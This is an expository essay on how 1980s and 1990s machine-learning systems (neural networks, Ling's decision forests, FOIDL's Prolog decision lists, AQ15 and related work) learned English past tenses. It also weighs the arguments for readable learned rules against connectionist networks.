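# Readable Learned Rules versus Neural Networks and Decision Forests in 1990s Machine Learning

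## Learning English past tenses with networks, trees and rules

In the late 1980s and the 1990s, several research groups wrote programs that learned from examples to form the past tense of English verbs. The programs produced neural networks, sets of decision trees, or short lists of logical rules. The groups argued mostly about which of these got more new verbs right, but Mooney and Califf, in *Induction of First-Order Decision Lists* (1995), also counted it as an advantage that people could read their rules.

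The past tense is a tiny part of English. It drew so much attention because people add *-ed* to verbs they have never heard before, which looks like following a rule, and in 1986 two cognitive scientists built a network that did much the same without any written rules. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) looked back on that network after 25 years and thought it was unclear who had won the debate.

### The task and the verbs

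The program receives the stem of a verb, such as *talk*, and has to produce the past tense, *talked*. Most verbs are regular, and in speech their ending has three forms, depending on the last sound of the stem. After *t* or *d*, the ending is an extra syllable, as in *extended*. After any other voiceless consonant (one made without vibrating the vocal cords), it is a *t* sound, as in *talked*. After everything else, it is a *d* sound, as in *solved*.

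Irregular verbs form the past tense in other ways. Some change a vowel, *cut* does not change at all, and *went* looks nothing like *go*. But many belong to families, such as *sing/sang*, *ring/rang* and *spring/sprang*, so a program has some chance of producing the right past tense for an irregular verb that was not in its training data. It can also apply these patterns to the wrong verbs, as children do when they say *brang* instead of *brought*.

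The later systems shared their data. Ling, in *Learning the Past Tense of English Verbs* (1994), used about 1,400 pairs of stem and past tense from a list that the psychologist Brian MacWhinney had compiled for a network. Mooney and Califf then took their verbs from the file that Ling published, and counted 1,390 distinct pairs. The file gives each verb twice, once in ordinary spelling and once in UNIBET, a code that writes each of 36 phonemes (speech sounds) as a single character:

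| Verb | Stem in UNIBET | Past tense in UNIBET |
|---|---|---|
| abandon, abandoned | `6b&nd6n` | `6b&nd6nd` |
| benefit, benefited | `bEn6fIt` | `bEn6fItId` |
| become, became | `bIk6m` | `bIkem` |

Ling kept only one past tense for verbs that have two, such as *hang* (*hanged* or *hung*), and the list had no two stems that sound alike, so no example contradicted another. The file also labels each verb as regular or irregular, but Ling's programs never received that label. The spelled version is harder to learn. Mooney and Califf attribute this mainly to consonant doubling, as in *grab* and *grabbed*, which occurs in English spelling but not in speech.

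### Neural networks and their weights

A neural network consists of simple units and the connections between them. Each connection has a number, its weight. To present a word, the program switches some of the input units on and leaves the rest off. Each output unit then adds up the weights on its connections from the active inputs:

$$net_i = \sum_j a_j w_{ij}$$

Here $a_j$ is 1 if input unit $j$ is on and 0 if it is off, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight from input $j$ to output $i$. In the network of 1986, which Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, described, output unit $i$ comes on with probability

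$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(net_i - \theta_i)/T}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the unit's threshold and $T$ is a fixed number that sets how random the response is. All the weights start at zero. After each example the program compares every output unit with the right answer. If a unit stayed off when it should have come on, the program adds 1 to the weight from every active input and takes 1 off the threshold. If a unit came on when it should have stayed off, the program does the reverse. It leaves correct units alone.

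Rumelhart and McClelland, who had issued the work as a report in 1985, first showed the method on a toy network with eight inputs and eight outputs. Every input pattern has one active unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and one from 7 and 8. The rule is to copy the first two and swap the last, so that 2-4-7 becomes 2-4-8. There are eighteen patterns, and one of them breaks the rule: 1-4-7 stays 1-4-7. (Think of the rule as "add *-ed*" and of the exception as an irregular verb.) After 500 rounds of training on all eighteen, the weights into the last two output units were these:

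| From input unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To output unit 7 | 71 | −28 | −29 | 70 | −28 | −28 | −92 | 106 |
| To output unit 8 | −70 | 27 | 28 | −70 | 27 | 28 | 91 | −106 |

For the regular pattern 2-5-7, output 7 receives −28 − 28 − 92 = −148 and stays off, while output 8 receives 27 + 27 + 91 = 145 and turns on, which is the swap the rule requires. For the exception, 1-4-7, output 7 receives 71 + 70 − 92 = 49 and output 8 receives −70 − 70 + 91 = −49, so there is no swap. The network gets both right, but it uses the same sixteen numbers for both, and no single entry in the table represents the rule or the exception. Raising the 71 to make the exception safer would also push the regular pattern 1-5-7 towards the wrong answer.

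A patient reader can still do the sums with so few numbers, but the verb network was far larger. Rumelhart and McClelland broke each word into overlapping triples of phonemes, so that *came* becomes (start)-k-A, k-A-m and A-m-(end). They described each triple by the phonetic features of its parts, such as "vowel" or "made at the back of the mouth". This took 460 input units and 460 output units. Keller (2024) calculates in *A Neural Network Model of the Past Tense* that the network therefore had 211,600 weights. A network like that is an opaque model, meaning that nobody can follow its workings by reading it.

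They trained it on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, and after ten rounds added 410 more, of which 334 were regular. For about twenty rounds after that the network favoured forms like *gived* for common irregular verbs that it had previously got right, and then it slowly recovered. Children go through a similar dip. (Critics replied that the sudden flood of regular verbs had produced the dip.)

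Rumelhart and McClelland tested the network on 86 new, rarer verbs, 72 regular and 14 irregular, and its score depends a good deal on what counts as correct. It set 91% of the phonetic features correctly, but guessing would get 50%, and one wrong feature can spoil a word. When they let it produce whole words, they counted any form whose strength passed a threshold of 0.2. For 48 of the 72 regular verbs, only the correct form passed. For another 12, the correct form passed along with a rival, such as *dripted* beside *dripped*. For six, including *jump* and *soak*, no form passed, and for the last six only wrong forms passed. The score on regular verbs is therefore 67% or 83%, depending on whether the 12 ambiguous answers count as correct. The network mostly treated the irregular verbs as regular (*catched*, *digged*), though *wept* and *clung* appeared as second candidates. Ling counted every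 ambiguous answer as wrong and found 37 errors in 86 verbs, or 43%.

Some of the errors are hard to imagine from any English speaker, such as *membled* for the past tense of *mail* and *toureder* for that of *tour*. Rumelhart and McClelland noted that most of these odd forms barely passed the threshold, and thought that extra connections among the output units could filter out many of them.

The linguists Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected, among many other things, that such a network has nothing that stands for "the stem", so it cannot represent the knowledge that one adds an ending to the stem. MacWhinney and Leinbach (1991) answered the critics with a new network in *Implementations are not conceptualizations*. It had two layers of 200 hidden units between input and output, and it learned by backpropagation, which uses the errors at the output to work out how to adjust the weights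 in earlier layers. It also had connections that copied the input straight to the output, which helps when most of the word stays the same. The network represented words in UNIBET, with each phoneme in a numbered slot, instead of using the triples.

MacWhinney and Leinbach reported that the new network learned the past tense much better than the old one had, but they gave little evidence of how it handled new verbs. According to Ling, they trained it on 1,650 verbs for 24,000 rounds and tested it on 13 unseen verbs. All 13 were irregular, and the network got nine wrong. Without unseen regular verbs, the test could not show whether the network had learned the general pattern.

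They also challenged anyone who preferred symbols and rules to produce a working program that learned the task better, arguing that "the proper way of debating conceptualizations is by contrasting competitive implementations." Ling and Marin Marinov took up the challenge in 1993 with the Symbolic Pattern Associator, or SPA, which learns decision trees. Mooney and Califf followed in 1995 with FOIDL, which learns ordered rules.

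### Decision trees and two kinds of forest

A decision tree is a series of questions. Each answer leads down a branch to another question or to a leaf, which gives the result. To build a tree, the learning program chooses the question that best separates the examples by their correct result, divides the examples by the answer, and repeats this within each branch until all the examples there have the same correct result.

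Ling illustrates this with four spelled verbs, *afford*, *eat*, *launch* and *leave*, and a tree whose only job is to give the first letter of the past tense. One question is enough, namely what the first letter of the stem is. If it is *a* the result is *a*, if it is *l* the result is *l*, and if it is *e* the result is *a*, because the only example was *eat* and *ate*. (A program that knew just these four verbs would start the past tense of *enter* with an *a*. More examples would force it to ask more questions.)

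A decision tree gives only one result, and a past tense has many letters, so Ling grew a separate tree for each letter position in the output. A word with room for 15 letters needs 15 trees. The first tree gives the first letter, the second gives the second letter, and so on, and each can use the entire stem. Ling called the set a "forest". A single tree that chose among whole words would have far too many possible results, and the program would learn nothing about the words' parts.

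Most people in machine learning today take "forest" to mean many trees that all predict the same output, as in bagging and random forests. The program grows each tree with some randomness, for instance from a different random sample of the examples, and takes a vote or an average of their predictions. Here, that kind is called a voting forest, and "decision forest" means Ling's kind, which has one tree per output position. Mooney and Califf meant Ling's kind when they contrasted their "very readable" programs with "complicated networks, decision forests, and pure logic programs" in 1995.

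The two kinds of forest are hard to read for different reasons. In a decision forest, the program has to learn "add *-ed*" again at every position where a stem can end, and the reader has to notice that these scattered pieces are all the same rule. But each letter is determined by a single tree, so a reader can find out why the fifth letter is *t* by following one path through that tree. In a voting forest, the result depends on many trees, so even a reader who fully understands one of them can't tell what the result will be.

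### Rules, with and without variables

Every path through a decision tree amounts to an if-then rule. One of Ling's covers stems of four phonemes that end in *k*:

*If the fourth input phoneme is k and the fifth is blank, then the fifth output phoneme is t.*

This turns *milk* into *milked*. Ling's example is *talk*, but that has only three phonemes. The rule is propositional, meaning it mentions only fixed attributes, here particular positions in the word. Irregular verbs yield rules of the same type with more conditions. Ling (1994), in *Predicting Irregular Past Tenses*, takes one from an actual tree: if the second phoneme is *p*, the fourth is the vowel of *spring*, the fifth is *ng* and the sixth is blank, then the fourth output phoneme is the vowel of *sprang*.

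Rules like these are readable in that a person can follow them step by step, but the system needs a great many of them. The rule for *milk* does not cover *talk*, whose *k* sound comes third, or *remark*, whose *k* sound comes later than fourth. The rules also assume a fixed number of slots, and Mooney and Califf complained that a system with 15 slots cannot handle a word of 16 letters.

A first-order rule avoids this by using variables. In the example from *Predicting Irregular Past Tenses*, if a stem consists of any number of phonemes followed by *n*, its past tense is the same phonemes followed by *n* and *d*. That single rule covers *abandon*, *listen* and every other regular stem ending in *n*.

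Mooney and Califf wrote their rules in Prolog, a programming language in which a program is a list of logical statements called clauses. Learning such programs from examples and background definitions goes by the name of inductive logic programming. To show what they were after, they gave a four-clause program of the kind that an experienced programmer might write. With the variables renamed it looks like this:

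```
past(Stem,Past) :- split(Stem,Front,[e,e,p]), split(Past,Front,[e,p,t]), !.
past(Stem,Past) :- split(Stem,Front,[y]), split(Past,Front,[i,e,d]), !.
past(Stem,Past) :- split(Stem,Front,[e]), split(Past,Stem,[d]), !.
past(Stem,Past) :- split(Past,Stem,[e,d]).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". `split(Word,Front,End)` is true when the word consists of a nonempty front part followed by a nonempty ending. Under the first clause, if the stem is some front part plus *eep*, the past tense is the same front part plus *ept*. For *sleep*, the front part is *sl* and the result is *slept*. The other clauses change *y* to *ied*, add *d* after *e*, and add *ed*.

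The exclamation mark is the cut. Prolog normally treats clauses as alternatives, so if asked for another answer after *slept*, it would continue down the list and return *sleeped*. Once Prolog reaches a cut, it keeps the answer it has and ignores the clauses below. The special cases therefore go at the top, and the general rule at the bottom handles the rest. Mooney and Califf call such a list a first-order decision list.

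The model is also transparent, because the rules on the page compute the answer. A reader can check them by hand and find their errors without running a program. For example, the second clause turns *play* into *plaied* because *play* ends in *y*, and the first turns *peep* into *pept*. Adding a clause for stems in *ay* above the second clause corrects *play*.

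## The case for learned rules that people can read

The demand for readable programs predates the argument about verbs. It came from people who built expert systems, programs that give specialist advice by applying a set of rules. They had hoped to get the rules by interviewing specialists, but specialists often cannot put what they know into words. Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues argued in *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15* (1986) that experts are better at supplying good examples of their decisions than at writing down rules, so a program should learn the rules from the examples. People then have to decide whether to trust rules that no person wrote.

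Supporters gave four reasons for making learned rules readable. People can find mistakes in the rules before using them, specialists can compare them with what they already know, readers may discover something new in them, and other programs can build on them. Papers of the period tend to treat these reasons as one, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### A postulate and three criteria

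In 1983 Ryszard Michalski, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, made readability a requirement for machine learning and called this the comprehensibility postulate. He argued that a learning program should produce a symbolic description similar in meaning and structure to what a human expert might produce from the same observations. He wanted a person to be able to understand each part of the description as a single piece of information and state it directly in ordinary language.

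The postulate does not provide a way to measure any of this. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, proposed three criteria in 1988 that are easier to test. A program meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it receives more examples. To meet the strong criterion, it must also express what it has learned in symbols. To meet the ultra-strong criterion, it must teach what it has learned to people, who must then do better than people who only studied the examples. (Researchers first ran such a test about thirty years later.)

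A neural network can meet the weak criterion. SPA and FOIDL also meet the strong one, because their trees and Prolog clauses are symbolic. The past tense is a poor test of the ultra-strong criterion, at least with English speakers, because they can already do the task.

Rules expressed in symbols can still be hard for people to follow. Michie's *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills* (1995) gives an example from Alen Shapiro's work on chess endings in which White has a king and a pawn one step from promotion, and Black has a king and a rook. The program had to learn whether White, who moves next, is winning. Using 36 basic attributes of the position, it produced a single decision tree with 83 nodes, which Michie called "an end-game theory for Martians". The tree meets the strong criterion but fails Michalski's postulate, because no chess master would describe the ending that way.

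Shapiro then worked with a chess master, who named eight intermediate concepts, and the program learned a small tree for each. The top rule now fits in a sentence. White wins if White can safely capture the rook, or if none of four obstacles is present, such as a black piece controlling the promotion square. Two of the obstacles have their own learned trees, and the structure has four levels. Endgame specialists who questioned the system felt that it understood the ending better than they did, though this was only their impression. The readable version also depended on a person to supply the concepts.

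### Finding errors before use

Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, wanted rules that both computers and people could interpret. They thought it dangerous to automate such things as air-traffic control and warnings of nuclear accidents without such rules. In those settings, people need to find a faulty rule before it causes harm.

Their report gives a small example of a reader stopping an error. CIGOL, an inductive logic programming system by Stephen Muggleton, was learning which placements of a white king, a white rook and a black king are illegal in chess when White is to move. A placement is illegal if two pieces share a square, the kings are adjacent, or the black king is in check. The user entered two illegal positions, both with the rook on h1. The kings were on c4 and d5 in one position and on c5 and d6 in the other.

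CIGOL then proposed that, with the rook on h1, any position with the white king on the c-file and the black king on the d-file is illegal. Both examples fit this rule, but the user rejected it because the kings could be at opposite ends of the board. CIGOL's next proposal added a condition relating the ranks (rows) of the two kings. CIGOL had invented a relation, `p39`, that held between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6, and when it prompted the user for a name, the user typed `adjacent`.

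Michie and Hayes-Michie also describe a version that accepted every proposal automatically. They report, without giving figures, that wrong generalisations usually got into its programs. The comparison supports having a person read the proposals, but they assumed that this person was always right, which is reasonable for the rules of chess. Where nobody knows the right answer, a person can only reject rules that conflict with the little that is known.

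People know the past tenses of English verbs, so a reader of Mooney and Califf's clauses can spot an error such as *plaied* instead of *played* without running them. Rumelhart and McClelland had to test their 1986 network on *jump* to find out that it produced no past tense for that verb.

### Checking rules against what specialists know

In 1986, Michalski and his colleagues tested AQ15, a program that learned propositional rules, on three medical problems. For each diagnosis, it searched for combinations of conditions that were true of patients with that diagnosis and no others. A diagnosis could have many of these rules, and a patient had to satisfy every condition of at least one to be given that diagnosis.

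The three data sets came from the Institute of Oncology in Ljubljana. One had 148 patients who had undergone lymphography, an X-ray of the lymphatic system, with four possible diagnoses. Another had 286 breast cancer patients, and the task was to predict whether the cancer would return within five years. The last had 339 patients whose original tumour could be in any of 22 places. The program learned from 70% of the patients in each set, and Michalski and colleagues tested the rules on the other 30%. They did this four times with different random splits and averaged the results.

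They also tried removing some of the rules. For each rule, AQ15 recorded how many training patients it covered and how many of those no other rule covered. In the most drastic version, they kept only one rule for each diagnosis, the one that covered the most patients.

| Problem | Rules kept | Number of rules | Conditions in total | Accuracy | Specialists | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
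| Lymphography | All | 12 | 37 | 81% | 85% (estimate) | 25% |
| Lymphography | One per diagnosis | 4 | 10 | 82% | 85% (estimate) | 25% |
| Breast cancer | All | 41 | 160 | 60% | 64% | 50% |
| Breast cancer | One per outcome | 2 | 7 | 68% | 64% | 50% |
| Original tumour | All | 104 | 551 | 39% | 42% | 5% |
| Original tumour | One per location | 20 | 112 | 29% | 42% | 5% |

The breast cancer result is the most striking, because two rules did at least as well as 41. The size of the gain is unclear, since Michalski and colleagues give the accuracy of the full set as 60% in their table and 66% in their text. For lymphography, the extra percentage point amounts to about two patients over all four tests, and the specialists' 85% was an untested estimate. For the tumours, keeping only one rule per location lowered accuracy by ten points. A milder cut, which removed only the rules that each covered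 just one patient not covered by any other rule, left 42 rules and an accuracy of 41%.

The short lists are less transparent than they look. A patient may fit none of the remaining rules, and then AQ15 calculates how nearly the patient fits each one:

$$\text{fit} = \frac{n}{N}\prod_k m_k$$

Here $n$ is the number of training patients the rule covers, and $N$ is the total number of training patients. For each condition $k$, $m_k$ is 1 if the patient meets it. Otherwise, $m_k$ is the number of values the condition allows divided by the number of possible values. Suppose a rule covers 50 of 100 training patients and has two conditions. A new patient meets the first but not the second, which allows two of five possible values. The fit is 0.5 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.2. With one rule per diagnosis, AQ15 picks the diagnosis with the highest fit.

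A physician who had memorized all four lymphography rules might still be unable to predict the program's answer without doing this sum. Removing rules also means that fewer patients match any rule exactly, so more cases depend on the formula. Michalski and colleagues openly intended to divide the meaning of a concept between the written rules and the method of interpreting them.

They called the rules "easy to interpret and comprehend". But they measured only accuracy and length and reported no specialist's judgement of the rules, so there is no evidence that reading them added anything to the predictions, though it might have. They suggested that rules that uniquely covered few patients could reflect rare cases or errors in the data, and a physician could have checked the records to find out which. For the tumour data, this would have taken a lot of work and yielded little, because the full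 rules covered an average of only 2.3 training patients each. An oncologist would have learned very little about tumours in general from most of them.

### Rules as new knowledge

In the chemical study that Michie described in 1995, people did read the rules, and this changed the result. Researchers at Oxford and the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London wanted to predict which drugs best block the enzyme dihydrofolate reductase in the bacterium *E. coli*. They had test results for 55 related drugs. Others had already applied statistics and neural networks to the problem.

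The researchers used inductive logic programming to learn rules for comparing two drugs. The drugs share a basic structure, with different groups of atoms attached at numbered positions. Michie reproduces one rule, which says that drug A is better than drug B if all of these conditions hold:

- At position 3, drug A has a small, polar group that scores zero on two other chemical properties, one of them the ability to donate a hydrogen bond.
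- Drug A also has a group at position 4.
- Drug B has nothing at position 5.

A and B are variables, so the rule applies to any pair of drugs in the family. A chemist can also use the rule to decide what to make next, which is harder to do with a predicted score for one compound.

The program produced 59 rules. With help from specialists in the field, the researchers picked out the features that occurred most often and wrote seven "consensus rules" by hand. These predicted about 85% of cases correctly in cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside part of the data for testing. Neural networks, regression, and inductive logic programming without this help each reached about 67%.

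This is much better evidence for the value of readability than the medical study, although the readable rules alone predicted no better than the network did. Predictions improved after people read and rewrote the rules, which they could not have done with a table of weights. Michie adds that the rules helped the researchers better understand how the shapes of the molecules mattered.

The 85% may be too high, because Michie does not say whether the specialists wrote new consensus rules for each round of cross-validation. If they wrote them once, after seeing rules learned from all 55 drugs, the test drugs had already influenced the rules. The comparison also sets a program with expert help against programs without it. Michie expected purists to object that human intervention contaminates the study of learning algorithms, and answered that the algorithms should produce results that human brains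 can use. That is a good answer for a chemist who wants a drug, but the purists have a point if the goal is to compare algorithms. A fairer test would have let the same specialists work with the regression equation too.

Muggleton and De Raedt (1994), in *Inductive Logic Programming*, likewise counted the discovery of scientific knowledge among their field's achievements. Linguists, however, already knew the three regular verb endings, so a program that found them showed that it could learn but added little to what was known about English.

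### Reusing rules, and the missing variable

Pinker and Prince's *On Language and Connectionism* (1988) attributes some of the 1986 network's errors to its lack of a variable that can stand for any stem. Without one, the network can only learn responses to the particular sound features in its training verbs. If a new verb has too few familiar features, or features that the network associates with conflicting outputs, no answer may be clearly stronger than the noise.

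Pinker and Prince found signs of this in the six regular verbs for which the network gave no answer above the threshold. These verbs sound like each other, as *jump* and *pump* do, or like verbs the network got wrong, as *soak* sounds like *smoke*. None resembles the irregular families that might mislead a person. The network added the ending twice to other verbs, as in *typeded* and *steppeded*. Pinker and Prince counted 20 seriously wrong or missing answers among the 72 regular test verbs. A rule with a variable would treat all 72 alike, because it does not depend on which sounds are in the stem or how often they occurred in training.

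Native speakers seem to treat unfamiliar stems this way too. Ling cites experiments by Prasada and Pinker in which speakers added the regular ending to strange-sounding invented verbs just as well as to ordinary-sounding ones, as long as the invented verbs did not resemble irregular ones.

Ling also argued that when a network's knowledge of the past tense sits in a large table of weights, it is unclear how to combine it with knowledge of vocabulary, other word forms and sentence structure. Rules can share categories, so a program that has learned "stem" and "voiced consonant" from verbs can use both for nouns. The regular plural works almost exactly like the regular past tense. *Cats* ends in a voiceless *s* because *t* is voiceless, and *dogs* ends in a *z* sound because *g* is voiced.

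Inductive logic programming makes this kind of reuse easy, since examples, existing knowledge and learned rules all have the same form. Muggleton and De Raedt illustrate it with a family. The program already has the rule that X is the grandfather of Y if X is the father of some Z and Z is a parent of Y. It knows that Henry is Jane's father and that Jane is the mother of John and Alice, but it has no definition of "parent". Given that Henry is the grandfather of John and Alice, it can learn this clause:

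```
parent(X,Y) :- mother(X,Y).
```

The clause fits straight into the grandfather rule, and other programs can use it as well. (It is also easy to see what is missing, namely that fathers are parents too.)

It is unclear how far all this supports readable models, because a system can use variables without being readable. Pinker and Prince remarked that one cannot easily point to rules inside a network, but that this means little, because the same is true of the circuit diagram of a computer that proves theorems. Conversely, Ling's propositional rules are readable but have no variable for the stem. He acknowledged that SPA works with individual phonemes, as the networks do, and relied on further processing to turn its rules into first-order ones. Until someone does that processing, the 1988 objection also applies to his decision forest.

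Ling's experiments also covered only the past tense. He thought it "quite conceivable" that children acquire such categories across several parts of grammar, but he did not show a program doing so. His doubts about networks now look partly wrong, because language models handle past tenses, plurals and syntax with a single set of weights. Engineers can reuse what a network has learned by training it further, but they still cannot extract its past-tense rule and put it into another program, as they can with a Prolog clause.

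### One answer or the whole model

A person who uses an expert system often wants to know only why it gave a particular answer. Michie wrote that such systems display the sequence of rules that led to the answer, a method he considered somewhat trivial but quite effective. A physician can check those few conditions against a patient's records and ignore the rest of the model. Even the answers from Shapiro's 83-node tree could be explained this way, since any one position follows a single path through it.

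To check a rule as a general claim, a specialist needs to see more than the conditions that one patient met, but may not need to see the whole model. Muggleton and De Raedt point out that in pure logic programs one can add or delete a clause without worrying about the order of the others. Each clause is a separate claim that a specialist can accept or reject on its own. This is not true of FOIDL's decision lists. "Add *ed*" is false as a general statement about English verbs, and is acceptable at the bottom of a list only because the clauses above it handle the exceptions, so a specialist has to read those clauses to judge it.

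New knowledge can come from a small part of a model. The chemists kept only the common features of 59 rules, and one good rule would have been useful even if a network had made all the other predictions. But that part has to be a rule, because an explanation of why one drug worked better than another may not hold for the next pair.

A program can reuse a learned rule without a person reading it. CIGOL could use `p39` in further rules just as well as `adjacent`, and only people benefit from the better name. For another program to reuse a rule, the rule must be in a form that the program can run, with terms that match its own.

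Finding errors before use is the most demanding purpose. A program can explain an answer only after giving it, so nobody would see the faulty *y* clause at work until they entered a verb like *play*. To catch such mistakes in advance, a reader has to go through all the rules, including those for cases that have not come up yet. That is practical with Mooney and Califf's four clauses, but much less so with the 551 conditions AQ15 produced for tumours.

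## The case for neural networks without explicit rules

Mooney and Califf's four clauses show how their program forms the past tense, but may show nothing about how people form it. This was the main point of the connectionists, researchers who explain the mind with networks of simple units. Their claim was about what happens in a speaker's head, and if they are right, a list of rules can be readable and still be a bad theory of the mind. But they did not value opacity. Rumelhart and McClelland presented their toy network first because readers could look at its weights and see how it worked.

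### Rules as descriptions

People usually can't state the rules of their own language. Those who believed in mental rules therefore had to suppose that the mind stores them where speakers can't consciously access them, perhaps in a code that only the language system can use. Rumelhart and McClelland called this the "explicit inaccessible rule view". They suggested instead that speakers behave as if they followed rules, although no rules are written down in the brain. They illustrated this with the honeycomb, an example they took from the psychologist Elizabeth Bates. A rule can describe the honeycomb's regular pattern, but the pattern comes from balls of wax pressing against each other.

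An earlier network that recognised printed words provided some evidence for doing without explicit rules. People see letters more accurately in strings that look like English, such as SLET, than in random strings. Knowledge of spelling rules would explain this, but the network showed the same advantage with units for letters and whole words and no spelling rules. Both the network and human readers showed just as large an advantage for SLNT, which has no vowel and breaks the rules. The rules were therefore a good approximation of what people do, but the network was closer.

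The usual evidence for a past-tense rule was Jean Berko's 1958 experiment. She showed children a picture of a man who was "ricking", and they said that yesterday he *ricked*, a word they could not have heard before. Rumelhart and McClelland pointed out that the kindergarten and first-grade children gave the regular form for only 51% of the invented verbs. This doesn't settle much, because a child could know a rule and still fail to use it in a test. Kim Plunkett, another connectionist, said the general attitude was that rules are convenient approximations to a considerably more complex system.

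The honeycomb example shows that behaviour can be regular without written rules, but not that speakers have no rules. A network that produces *membled* as the past tense of *mail* may also be a wrong model of the mind. The argument has little force against a program such as FOIDL that only has to produce past tenses, because its clauses do compute its answers. It matters when someone treats learned rules as a description of whatever produced the examples. Even then, the rules can be useful. The chemists' seven consensus rules predicted which drugs would work, although the drug molecules do not use rules.

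### One set of weights for regular and irregular verbs

Rumelhart and McClelland used the toy network to show how a rule and an exception can share weights. They first trained it on just two patterns, one regular and one the exception 1-4-7, presenting each twenty times. It then set each output unit correctly about 90% of the time. With only two patterns, neither stood out as the exception. They then added the other sixteen patterns, all regular. Ten rounds later the network was swapping the last digit of 1-4-7 as well, because seventeen of every eighteen examples trained it to make that swap. After another thirty rounds it still got the exception wrong more than half the time, and after 500 it was nearly always right. The first two digits needed no special treatment because the network had to copy them in 1-4-7, as in every regular pattern.

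Irregular verbs are partly regular, as McClelland and Patterson argued in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections* (2002). If *keep* were regular, its past tense would be *keeped*, pronounced with a final *t*. The real form, *kept*, differs only in its vowel. A network can therefore use the weights it has learned from regular verbs for most of the word, and needs extra weights only to change the vowel when *ee* is followed by *p*. Training on *creep*, *sleep* and *weep* strengthens the same weights.

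The *eep* clause in Mooney and Califf's program would also produce *kept*, but it spells out the final *t* separately, with no connection to the ending of *helped*.

McClelland and Patterson sorted 181 irregular verbs into nine classes by what they share with regular ones:

| Examples | Regular part | Irregular part |
|---|---|---|
| *have*, *make* | Add *d* | Lose a consonant |
| *keep*, *say*, *tell* | Add *d* or *t* | Change the vowel |
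| *cut*, *hit* | End in *t* or *d* | Add nothing |
| *feed*, *ride*, *fight* | End in *t* or *d* | Change the vowel and add nothing |
| *burn*, *spell* | Add an ending | Use *t* where *d* is regular |
| *mean*, *deal* | Add an ending | Use *t* and change the vowel |
| *build*, *send* | End in *t* | Replace the final *d* |
| *bring*, *teach* | End in *t* | Change the vowel and the last consonants |
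| *sing*, *rise*, *fly* | Keep the stem's consonants | Change the vowel and add nothing |

Only *be*, *go*, *forgo* and *undergo* fall outside the table. The last class, with about 70 verbs, is the least convincing, because keeping the stem's consonants hardly marks the past tense. The other eight classes, which contain 59% of the irregular verbs, are good evidence that a separate list of exceptions would miss something.

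Similarity between verbs is harder to put into rules. *Sing*, *ring* and *spring* become *sang*, *rang* and *sprang*, but *cling* becomes *clung* and *bring* becomes *brought*. A rule that turns *ing* into *ang* either applies to the invented verb *cring* or does not. In a network, every known verb that resembles *cring* adds a little to the weights, so *crang* and *crung* can both be possible, with strengths that depend on how many similar verbs there are and how similar they are. The 1986 network's mistakes often reflected this kind of similarity. For example, it gave *slept* as the past tense of *slip*, presumably because *slip* resembles *sleep*. Someone writing rules could keep adding conditions to the *ang* rule so that it covered the right verbs, but would end up with something close to a list of them.

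How acceptable a regular past tense sounds may also be a matter of degree. McClelland and Patterson noticed that in Prasada and Pinker's experiments with invented verbs, people's raw ratings of the regular past tense differed between ordinary and strange-sounding stems. Prasada and Pinker attributed this to the oddness of stems like *ploamph* and subtracted people's ratings of the stems, which may have removed a real effect. Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes later used only invented stems that sounded acceptable. Some ended in sounds that are always followed by the regular ending in real verbs, such as the last sounds of *rush* and *laugh*; their collection had over 300 such verbs. People rated the regular past tense more highly for those stems, which would be unexpected if a single rule applied to every verb alike.

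This is evidence against crisp rules, but rules can have strengths attached. McClelland and Patterson conceded that experiments could become unable to distinguish a network from a rule-based model with graded strengths, gradual learning and information about individual words. Albright and Hayes were developing a model along these lines. A person could still read each rule in such a model but would have to do some arithmetic to work out the model's answer, as with AQ15's formula for partial matches.

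### The exchange of 2002

McClelland and Patterson were arguing with Steven Pinker and the neuroscientist Michael Ullman, who believed that speakers form the past tense using two mechanisms. In their account, speakers first search memory for an irregular form such as *held*, and apply the rule that adds *-ed* only if they find none. Pinker and Ullman accepted that memory works by association, much as a network does, and used this to explain why some people say *splung* for the invented verb *spling*. The two sides were therefore fairly close on irregular verbs and disagreed mostly about regular ones.

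One disagreement was over how suddenly children acquire the regular *-ed* ending. Pinker's group had reported that a boy called Adam first made an error like *goed* during a three-month period in which he went from using the ending in 0% of the places it was needed to 100%. The 100% figure was based on eight observations. James Hoeffner found that one could equally well choose a six-month period from the same data, with a rise from 24% to 44%. McClelland and Patterson concluded that children learn the ending gradually, over about a year, which fits these data better than sudden learning does.

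Researchers also disagreed about what brain damage showed. Ullman and colleagues had described a patient who produced 69% of irregular past tenses correctly but only 20% of regular ones, which would fit a damaged rule and an intact memory. But regular past tenses tend to end in longer groups of consonants, which are harder to say. Patterson and colleagues took ten patients who had done better on irregular verbs and tested them with words matched for difficulty of pronunciation. The patients produced 26% of the irregular forms and 29% of the regular ones. They still did better on irregular verbs when reading aloud, which Patterson and colleagues attributed to words like *ground* and *rose* that are also concrete nouns.

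Pinker and Ullman had a better argument based on the verb *ring*. People *rang* the bell, but soldiers *ringed* the city, so a system that receives only the sound of the stem cannot get both right. They argued that the second verb comes from the noun *ring*, so the speaker has no irregular past tense to retrieve and applies the regular rule. McClelland and Patterson preferred an explanation based on meaning. They cited experiments by Michael Ramscar in which people tended to say *frank* for the invented verb *frink* when its context suggested drinking, and were more likely to say *frinked* when it suggested blinking. Whether people thought the verb came from a noun made no difference. But meaning can't be the whole explanation because, as Pinker and Ullman observed, *take* still becomes *took* in phrases like *took a bath* and *took over a company*.

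The *ring* argument counts equally against the symbolic programs of the 1990s. SPA and FOIDL also received only the stem, and Ling's list contained no two verbs that sound alike, so none of these programs was tested on the problem.

### Two learners and one set of examples

MacWhinney offered a different defence in 1993, after rebuilding his network in response to Ling and Marinov's decision forest. He reported that the network and the forest now generalised about equally well. He argued that this was bound to happen, because two powerful systems given the same data will both extract every regularity in it.

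If MacWhinney was right, anyone who wants a readable model could always choose one without losing anything.

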